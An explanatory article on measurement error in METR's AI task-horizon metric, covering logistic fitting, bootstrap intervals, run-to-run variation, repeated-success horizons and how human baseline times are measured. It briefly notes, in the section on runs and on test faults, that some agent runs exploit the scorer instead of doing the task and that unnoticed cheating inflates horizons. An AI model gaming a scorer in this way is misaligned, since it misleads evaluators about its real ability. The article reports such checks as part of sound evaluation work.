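# Measurement error in AI task horizons: repeated runs, human time estimates and the shortage of long tasks

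## How a task horizon is estimated

A task horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. The agent is an AI model together with the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted one scale for both very weak and very strong models, because models quickly reach the top of ordinary benchmarks and a percentage on one benchmark can't be converted into a percentage on another. On their scale, GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has one of 110 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months in between.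 By March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

People use task horizons to compare models and to forecast. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The estimates are also quite uncertain, and METR's confidence interval for a single model often spans a factor of two in each direction. An agent that passes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next. People and evaluators disagree about how long a task takes a person. The task suite also has few long tasks, which matter most for the strongest agents.

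A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, according to METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Tasks, human times and runs

The procedure begins with a fixed collection of tasks, the task suite, which METR assembled from three sources:

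- Software atomic actions (SWAA) are single-step decisions from a programmer's day that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is a varied set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench is a handful of machine learning research problems, each with a human time of eight hours.

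METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure the oldest models, which fail every task longer than a minute. Longer tasks in the suite include working out conversion rules from example files and writing a script that applies them (56 minutes), and writing custom graphics-card code to make a trading simulator 30 times faster (eight hours). The March 2025 suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks. METR replaced it in January 2026 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks: 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench (METR, 2026).

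METR assigns each task a single human completion time. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. When no usable timing exists, someone with relevant knowledge estimates the time.

The agent then attempts every task in several separate runs, starting afresh each time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now says it launches six. A program scores each run. The analysis needs a pass or fail, so METR sets a threshold on any task with a graded score. The HCAST threshold is the target score that the human attempts also had to reach. The RE-Bench threshold is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem. Human reviewers check runs that software or colleagues have flagged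 as exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task, and rescore them if necessary.

Pass-or-fail scoring ignores partial progress, which matters most on hard tasks. An agent that gets most of the way to the human score on a RE-Bench problem receives a zero. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought this overstated the horizons of recent models, since averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

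### The curve

The data for one agent are now a set of points, one per task. Human time runs along the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling takes up the same width, and the agent's success rate runs up the vertical axis. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and here falls from left to right:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, p is the predicted probability of success, t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the human time at which the predicted probability of success is 50%.

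The form of the curve comes from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, in which a candidate's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. Exam designers estimate difficulty from candidates' answers, whereas METR sets it beforehand as the logarithm of human time. This makes each agent's horizon independent of how other agents did and gives it in minutes or hours instead of ability points. The drawback is that anything else that makes a task hard for an AI appears as scatter around the curve.

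Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives the same shape from a toy model. It assumes that a longer task contains more subtasks, each of random difficulty, and that the hardest one decides the outcome. The agent also gets random draws, their number proportional to its ability, and passes if its highest draw beats the task's highest. The chance that an agent with a 50% horizon of h passes a task of length t is then h / (h + t), which is the logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1 in natural logarithms. Hilton ran METR's code on the 2025 data and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for the AI models, most of them a little under 1.

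The slope depends on the base of the logarithm. METR's code uses base 2, so its slopes give the change in log-odds per doubling of human time. The same curve in natural logarithms has a slope about 1.44 times as large. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope is 0.70 in base 2 and 1.01 in natural logarithms. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope on the original suite as roughly 0.6 per doubling, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

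A horizon only makes sense if the slope is reasonably steep. In the same work, METR set aside benchmarks on which most models had a slope below 0.25, where doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On questions about videos, for example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would drop below half only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. Human time is a much better predictor on METR's own suite, where it accounts for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

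Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Many tasks come in families of similar tasks, on which an agent's results tend to agree, so each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 therefore counts four times as much as a standalone task. TH1.1 has about 80 families, with between 1 and 20 tasks each. METR found that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

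A mistake in the fitting mattered rather more. Until 3 March 2026 METR's code included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. (The average slope of 0.6 predates the correction, so it is a little on the low side.)

Since h comes from a curve fitted to all the points, it is not the length of the longest task an agent has completed, and the two can differ widely. For example, o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks of more than four hours. One line in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a data page that republishes the estimates, wrongly describes the horizon as the length of the longest completed task, although the page's fuller account of the method describes the fitted curve correctly.

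### An agent with a four-hour horizon

For example, an agent might have a horizon of h = 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the formula gives a σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%, chance of success. A 16-hour task is two doublings above it, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or 23%.

| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
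| 15 minutes | 4 below | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 below | 77% |
| 2 hours | 1 below | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 above | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 above | 23% |

This agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It passes about eleven in twelve of the 15-minute tasks and nearly a quarter of the 16-hour ones.

The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve stands at 80%. With the slope in natural logarithms, METR's formula is:

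80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 1/4 is the odds of failure at 80% success (20 to 80). A slope of 0.6 per doubling must first be multiplied by 1.44, which gives about 0.87. Raising 1/4 to the power 1/0.87 gives about 0.2, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. Using 0.6 directly in the formula would give 24 minutes, half the correct answer.

The formula can be checked against real data from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Hilton's rerun, the model's curve crosses 50% at 5.9 doublings above one minute, or 60 minutes, and the formula then gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

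The 80% horizon depends on the slope as well as on h, so it can be wrong even when the 50% horizon is right. If two agents both had a 50% horizon of four hours, but one had the shallowest slope in Hilton's table and the other had the steepest, their 80% horizons would be 34 and 70 minutes respectively.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

METR's 95% confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates the collection of fresh data by drawing from the existing data with replacement, so that some items turn up several times and others not at all. The hierarchy is that of the suite, where runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to families. One round, for one agent, goes like this:

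1. Draw families at random with replacement, as many as the suite contains. With 80 families, a typical round leaves out a little over a third of them.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs with replacement. A task with five passes in eight runs may come out with three this time, or seven. A task with eight passes in eight always comes out with eight.
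4. Recompute the family weights, refit the curve and record the new horizon.

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 such rounds. The interval covers the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. In January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. The interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

Steps 1 and 2 replace the tasks, so that interval describes how far the estimate might move if METR built a new suite of the same kind. It is much wider than the range of results expected from running the same agent on the same tasks again. METR points out that its intervals therefore overstate the variation between runs.

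In another respect, the interval is too narrow. The bootstrap holds the human times fixed, so if METR rates a task at ten hours and a typical skilled person would need four, the task counts as ten hours in all 10,000 rounds and the error doesn't widen the interval. METR says its model leaves out noise in the human times, which it calls an important source of uncertainty. Every round also fits a logistic curve, though other falling curves would fit the points about as well. Resampling also can't produce tasks of lengths that the suite lacks.

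### Where the errors enter

The height of each point is the task's success rate across its runs. With eight runs, that rate can take only nine values, 12.5 percentage points apart, so one different outcome moves the point by that amount. The bootstrap accounts for this error in step 3.

Human times set the tasks' positions on the horizontal axis. Near the four-hour agent's horizon, changing the human time by a factor of two changes predicted success by about 15 percentage points. If METR rates a task at eight hours when it really takes a person four, the agent still passes it half the time, but the curve predicts 35%, so the fit raises the estimated horizon. Rating a task's human time too short lowers the estimate.

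The right-hand end of the curve has little data behind it. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours and only a few dozen of eight hours or more. That range covers most of the decline for the four-hour agent, whose predicted success falls to about 15% at 30 hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and the same slope would still pass 37% of 30-hour tasks. Nearly all the suite's tasks would then lie on the upper half of that agent's curve, so the estimate would depend heavily on the assumed logistic shape and a small number of long tasks. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

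## Variation between repeated runs of the same agent

With only six to eight runs per task, chance affects every success rate in METR's data, but this adds fairly little error to the horizon. Much more of the error comes from large differences in how hard tasks are for an AI, even when they take people equally long.

### Why runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a small difference near the start can change everything that follows.

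Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. They tested three models, each with two sets of agent software and at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times on all 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs.

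Runs usually diverged almost immediately. For one agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through. In another example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording, after which one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched one file put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the other found the right place and passed.

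Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token. Runs at this setting can still differ because computers round their intermediate results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. These rounding differences can change which token is most probable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the spread between runs never shrank at temperature zero and sometimes grew. Using temperature zero can also change the ability that evaluators want to measure. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

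Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that compares how consistently models behave, describes a similar pattern at the level of whole actions, in which agents choose similar types of action from run to run but in different orders.

Faults in the test system add more variation. METR often has to restart runs because the software that hosts the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing. It also checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget. An unnoticed breakdown or budget shortfall can cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, which lowers the horizon. Cheating that goes unnoticed raises the horizon because the run is counted as a success.

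Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more between runs on longer tasks, because early differences have more time to compound. They didn't test this on tasks that take many hours, so it remains a plausible guess.

### Variation within tasks and between tasks

An agent could reach a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks by having an even chance on every task, or by always passing half of them and always failing the rest. Repeating runs on the same tasks would make the estimated success rate much more precise in the first case but no more precise in the second.

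GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

To derive the effect on the estimate, suppose a suite has m independent tasks of equal length, the agent makes n runs on each, and its true probability of success on task i is pᵢ.

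1. A single run scores 1 or 0, with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of n runs therefore varies around pᵢ with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n.
2. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over tasks. This is the within-task variance, and n runs reduce its contribution to W/n.
3. The probabilities pᵢ also differ from task to task. Let B be their variance, the between-task variance. More runs on the same tasks don't reduce it.
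4. The two sources add up, and averaging over m tasks divides the sum by m.

Var(average success rate) = (B + W/n) / m

Rough values for B and W follow from GPT-5's breakdown if the agent's chance of success on the mixed third is set at 50%. The three groups then have success probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.5. B is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.167, and W is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 0.083. B + W/6 is therefore 0.181 with six runs, and it would be 0.167 with infinitely many. The standard error is proportional to the square root of these numbers, so going from six runs to infinitely many would reduce it by only about 4%.

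With 30 such tasks and six runs on each, the standard error is √(0.181/30), or 7.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the success rate is about 15 points each way. A slope of 0.6 per doubling also changes the success rate by about 15 points per doubling near the horizon. The 95% interval for the horizon is therefore about one doubling, or a factor of 2, in each direction. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

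| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the success rate | 95% interval for the horizon, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 9.1 points | factor of 2.29 |
| 30 | 6 | 7.8 points | factor of 2.02 |
| 30 | infinitely many | 7.5 points | factor of 1.96 |
| 60 | 6 | 5.5 points | factor of 1.64 |
| 180 | 1 | 3.7 points | factor of 1.40 |

The second and last rows both use 180 runs, and spreading the runs over more tasks gives a much narrower interval. New tasks cost more than new runs, since someone has to build each task and find out how long it takes a person.

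These numbers are only illustrative, because METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, tasks in the same family tend to give similar results, and the slope is uncertain. The result is still close to METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from about half the estimate to 2.3 times the estimate.

The assumed probabilities could also be wrong. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task passes all six runs 53% of the time, so GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it passed in all six. If its chance of passing was 90% on the third of tasks it always passed and 10% on the third it always failed, infinitely many runs would cut the standard error by about 10% instead of 4%. That is still much less than the 29% cut from doubling the number of tasks.

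Repeated runs matter more when the tasks stay fixed, as when comparing two agents on a particular benchmark. B then drops out and only W/n remains. In the SWE-bench experiment, the median standard deviation of a single run's score was 1.5 points. With 500 tasks, that implies a W of about 0.11, a little above the 0.083 for GPT-5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at that level of noise, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement at the 5% significance level requires about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement requires 36.

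Few benchmarks have close to that many runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on a series of changes to web applications, ran each closed-source model three times and each open-source model once. It warns that score gaps of about 0.01, such as the gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3, don't establish a ranking. It also notes that the spread between runs excludes the between-task error, which comes from the choice of the 32 applications.

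### Unanimous runs

METR's GPT-5 breakdown covers one model and one range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at the runs of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and counted how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If each run were an independent draw with the probability given by the fitted curve, this would happen for about 60% of model-task pairs. It happened for 83%.

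The expected figure is already high because most tasks are far from any given model's horizon. A model with a 92% chance of passing a short task passes all six runs about 61% of the time. At the horizon, where the chance is 50%, six independent runs all agree only 3% of the time. GPT-5's runs agreed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so the fitted curve poorly predicts the results on individual tasks there.

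Runs on the same task can look correlated even if they don't influence each other. The curve only uses the task's human time, and the task may be much easier or harder for an AI than that time suggests.

Nguyen and Fithian account for this with a beta-binomial model. Each pair of an AI model and a task has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a distribution on the range from 0 to 1), and the runs are independent draws with that probability. A parameter ρ sets how far the probabilities spread around their mean. As ρ approaches 0, every pair with the same predicted probability has the same success probability, and the runs are ordinary independent draws. As ρ approaches 1, the AI model either always or never passes a given task.

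In such a model, n runs are worth as much as this many independent ones:

effective runs = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the GPT-5 illustration, the correlation between runs is B/(B + W), or 2/3. Six runs are then worth about 1.4 independent ones, and infinitely many are worth 1.5. (This 2/3 isn't an estimate of Nguyen and Fithian's ρ. Their model first gives each task a difficulty that is common to all the AI models, so their ρ covers only the correlation that remains.)

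The correction matters when some tasks have more runs than others. A simple fit that treats all runs as independent gives a task with 24 runs four times the weight of a task with six. With a correlation of 2/3, the 24 runs carry as much information as 1.5 independent runs and the six carry as much as 1.4, so the two tasks should have almost equal weight. METR handles this more simply by dividing each task's weight by its number of runs.

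Treating the runs as independent mainly makes the data look more informative than they are. It doesn't necessarily put the curve in the wrong place, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. METR's bootstrap doesn't treat runs as independent, because it resamples whole task families and tasks as well as runs.

### Reruns on two platforms

A direct way to measure run noise is to evaluate the same agent twice on the same tasks. METR came close to doing this in January 2026, when it moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. METR compared the results of five models on the TH1.0 tasks:

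| Model | Horizon on Vivaria | Horizon on Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The 30-task illustration gives a rough estimate of the effect of run noise alone. Both evaluations use the same tasks, so only the within-task variance matters, and the standard error of each success rate is √(0.083/180), or about 2.2 points. Two evaluations would give horizons within a factor of about 1.3 of each other 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's two horizons differ by about that factor, and GPT-4o's differ by more.

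The comparison also mixes run noise with the effects of the software, and these five pairs can't separate them. METR compared the scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. It suggests that the prompts and tools there suited those two models slightly better. In these pairs, run noise and software together moved the horizon by about a third at most, much less than METR's intervals allow for. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Vivaria, for example, ran from 56 to 247 minutes.

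METR repeated the comparison with three models on the newer TH1.1 tasks and found even smaller differences. GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 minutes on Vivaria and 5 on Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 and 57, and o3 had 116 and 119.

### Horizons for repeated success

Extra runs do little to make the 50% horizon more precise, but they can show how consistently an agent passes the same task, which a single run can't. This consistency may matter to someone who relies on the agent. Researchers measure it with pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

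The share of tasks an agent solves at least once in several runs can be much higher than the share it solves every time. In the SWE-bench experiment, one agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% all five times. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every issue, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. If it had solved the same issues on every run, both would have been 34.4%. The agent's results fall between these two cases, as GPT-5's do on METR's tasks. The Princeton tracker also shows a large gap between the two measures for every model it covers.

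The same idea can be applied to horizons by estimating the human time at which four runs all succeed half the time, instead of the human time at which one run does. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría did this with METR's data in a 2026 preprint, as reported by Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. On average across models, the ordinary horizon was 2.33 times as long as the four-success horizon on TH1.0 and 2.39 times as long on TH1.1. At these ratios, an agent with an ordinary horizon of four hours would have a four-success horizon of about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

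If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, requiring four successes in a row would shorten the horizon much more. A 50% chance of four successes would require an 84% chance on each run, and with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the agent reaches that only on tasks about one-seventh as long as its horizon. If the agent always or never passed each task, the horizon would not drop at all. In GPT-5's breakdown, if the agent has a 50% chance on each run of the tasks in the mixed third, it would pass four runs in a row on about 35% of tasks near its horizon. If the curve for four successes has the same slope, the horizon would be about half as long, which is fairly close to the measured value.

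### The 80% horizon when tasks of equal length differ

An agent with an 80% horizon of 48 minutes is estimated to succeed 80% of the time on average across 48-minute tasks, but its chance of success can differ from task to task. It might pass four fifths of these tasks every time and never pass the others.

In 2026, Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data with a model in which each task has its own random difficulty, centred on the value that its human time predicts. This model gives two versions of the 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, while the marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. According to Zhao's summary of the result, the marginal horizon is shorter by about an order of magnitude.

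An invented example shows why the two definitions differ. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours. It finds half of all tasks as hard as a typical task a quarter as long, and the other half as hard as one four times as long. Suppose also that, within each half, its log-odds of success fall by 1.2 each time task length doubles. On a task of average difficulty, the agent has an 80% chance of success at 108 minutes. On random tasks of that length, it passes nearly all of the easy kind but only about a quarter of the hard kind, so its average success rate reaches 80% only at about 47 minutes. The two definitions agree at 50% because the easy and hard tasks balance out there.

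Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, replied that the marginal definition is right and that he uses it in his own model, but he disagreed about the size of the effect. His 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had found too much variation in difficulty because the model included tasks whose human times are only estimates, and errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty. Barry's model treats these tasks separately and calculates horizons only from tasks that people have completed.

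Barry also thinks METR's published figures are closer to the marginal definition than to the typical one, although METR's method doesn't explicitly model the variation in difficulty. METR fits easy and hard tasks together, which makes the curve shallower. In the invented example, a single logistic curve fitted to all the tasks, with lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, has a slope of about 0.7 per doubling. Its 80% horizon is about an hour, which is closer to the marginal figure of 47 minutes than to the typical figure of 108 minutes.

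Moss and Barry therefore agree on what the 80% horizon should mean but get very different numbers from largely the same data. Barry presented his results in a forum discussion and hadn't yet published the full model, so the exchange doesn't settle which number is better. It suggests that 80% horizons are less certain than 50% horizons, because they depend on how the statistical model accounts for variation between tasks.

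### Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task

Some researchers have used the success curve to study how agents fail, treating a task as a period of time that the agent has to survive. The hazard is the risk that the agent fails in the next minute of human time, given that it hasn't failed yet. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that the hazard is constant, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. In 2026, after further analyses, he concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

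Zhao shows that the success curve alone can't support either conclusion. Suppose every task has a constant hourly risk of failure, but the agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. The agent's average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall from 27% in the first hour to about 4% per hour between the eighth and the sixteenth, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

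Zhao also gives a more general version, in which k describes how the risk changes within a task. The risk rises if k is above 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and falls if k is below 1. Under Zhao's model, a logistic success curve with a slope of β (in natural logarithms) is compatible with any k of at least β. Most of the slopes in Hilton's rerun of METR's data were a little under 1, so they are compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk.

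Repeated runs can narrow this down. With a constant risk, surviving a task twice is exactly as hard as surviving one task that is twice as long. If the risk rises, a task of double length is harder than two runs of the original. If it falls, the longer task is easier. In Zhao's model, where S(t) is the probability that one run succeeds on a task of length t, the relationship is:

P(two runs both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

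The curve for two successes is therefore the ordinary curve shifted by 1/k doublings, so k can be calculated from the size of the shift. For four successes, a constant risk would make the horizon four times shorter. Merlet Echavarría's ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 are well below four. Zhao converts them to 1/k values of about 0.61 and 0.63, which would mean a rising risk.

Zhao's own estimates from METR's data are consistent with this. No model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so there was no evidence that the risk falls. For GPT-5 on TH1.0, the estimate was 0.27, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.48. The five strongest models on TH1.0 all had intervals entirely below 1, as did nine of the ten strongest on TH1.1. However, none of those ten did when Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with timed human completions, so the TH1.1 result depends on where the human times come from.

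The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and writing. The conclusions also rest on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data. One is that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, although long tasks might well vary more than short ones. Another is that the runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Runs launched together might share a fault, so that they agree too often and a rising risk looks more likely than it is. Zhao found no sign of such faults, but the test would usually have missed a modest correlation.

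Another assumption is that a long task works like a short task that continues for longer. If long tasks are different in kind, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time, and the risk need not rise during any single task. Zhao suggests that repeated runs on progressively longer portions of the same task could distinguish the two explanations.

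## How human completion times are measured

The human times behind a horizon depend on whom METR hires, how it pays them and which of their attempts it counts. Some of these choices change the times by about a quarter. Others could change them by a factor of two or more, and the effects don't all go in the same direction. METR calls a timed attempt by a person a baseline and the person a baseliner.

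### From hiring to a task length

For the HCAST tasks, METR hired outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues describe how METR turned their work into task lengths:

1. The baseliner works on Vivaria, in the same computing environment as the agents, and tries to reach a target score.
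2. METR records the baseliner's screen and audio and reviews the recordings for cheating.
3. METR pays a bonus for completing the task and another for completing it faster than the other baseliners.
4. METR removes all failed attempts, along with any that had problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.
5. The task's length is the geometric mean of the remaining times.

RE-Bench problems have a fixed length of eight hours. For the SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees with a purpose-built web app, because its usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. The app's timer starts after the general instructions and stops when the person picks an answer. Three or four people attempted each task, and METR dropped the five tasks that more than one person failed. METR says very short tasks are still harder to time reliably.

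The 2025 study used over 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Of these, 249 were on SWAA tasks, and 236 of them succeeded. The other 558 were on HCAST and RE-Bench, and only 286 succeeded. These longer attempts account for nearly all the hours, at about four and a half hours each. (The paper's appendix counts differently and gives 286 successes out of about 460 HCAST attempts. The success rate is 51% on one count and 62% on the other.)

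Human baselines covered 148 tasks, and researchers estimated the lengths of another 21, all from HCAST. The other 76 HCAST tasks had fewer than four successful baselines each, on average. The 2026 suite still mixes observed and estimated times, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

### The choice of average

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean over the arithmetic mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, which means people differ by ratios more than by fixed amounts. They also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better.

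Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note on METR's website that using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise average times by about 25%. For example, attempts of one and four hours would average two and a half hours instead of two. If every task's time rose by 25%, every agent's horizon would also rise by 25%, but the slopes of the curves and the growth trend would not change.

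### Skill and context

More skilled baseliners would finish sooner, which would shorten the measured task lengths and lower the horizons. Kwa writes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, but doesn't estimate by how much. However, Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer. Horizons measured against average engineers would therefore be longer than the published ones.

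Context has a larger measured effect. Context here means knowledge that an experienced employee uses but that most outside experts lack and the task description doesn't include, such as familiarity with a particular codebase. METR designs its tasks to need little of it. Its staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

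METR also compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of its own code repositories. It chose recent issues that staff had needed to fix for their work, and maintainers graded the results as they would grade a colleague's code. It has times from both groups for four issues:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
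| Runs not reweighted in the bootstrap | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Part of a larger issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 14 | 1 |
| Comments to add in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | about 18.6 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. That range comes from four contractor attempts. One of them scored 0.25, meaning the code needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

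The contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on every issue. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the codebase than general slowness. If so, the ratio of contractor to maintainer time would be much smaller on long tasks, since an extra 80 minutes would make an eight-hour issue only 17% longer. Four short issues aren't enough to establish this, and larger issues may require more context. One issue took a maintainer nearly four hours, but METR has no contractor time for it.

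Contractors' times predicted AI agents' success on these issues reasonably well, but maintainers' times did not. For example, adding the comments took maintainers less than five minutes, but no agent fully succeeded in about 30 runs. Contractors often had to look up tools they didn't know, however, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider codebase. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a horizon corresponds better to the work of someone new to a project than to a maintainer's. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced maintainer much less than two hours.

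### Failed attempts

METR's task lengths leave out the time people spend on failed attempts. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after 3 and 5 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours. METR's method gives the task a length of √(3 × 5), or about 3.9 hours, which is the geometric mean of the two successful times.

Survival analysis is a way to include the failures. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so that their survival times are known only to exceed a certain value. Here, giving up after 8 hours counts as evidence that the person needed more than 8 hours. The simplest version, the exponential model, assumes that a person who is still working has the same chance of finishing in every hour. The best estimate of that hourly rate is the number of successes divided by the total hours worked:

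2 / (3 + 5 + 8 + 8) = 1/12

The mean time to finish is therefore 12 hours, about three times METR's figure.

Some of this gap arises because 12 hours is an arithmetic mean and 3.9 hours is a geometric one. An exponential distribution with an arithmetic mean of 12 hours has a geometric mean of about 6.7 hours. If the times are log-normal instead, the best fit to the same four attempts has a geometric mean of about 7.3 hours. Counting the failures therefore raises the geometric mean estimate for this task by about 70% to 90%.

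Kwa and colleagues left out failures partly because they would have needed many more baselines to estimate how people's chance of success depends on the time they spend. They also argue that a substantial fraction of people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps interruption or boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

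Not all of these causes justify excluding the attempt. Lack of expertise is the strongest reason to exclude it, because a task's length should reflect how long a skilled person takes.

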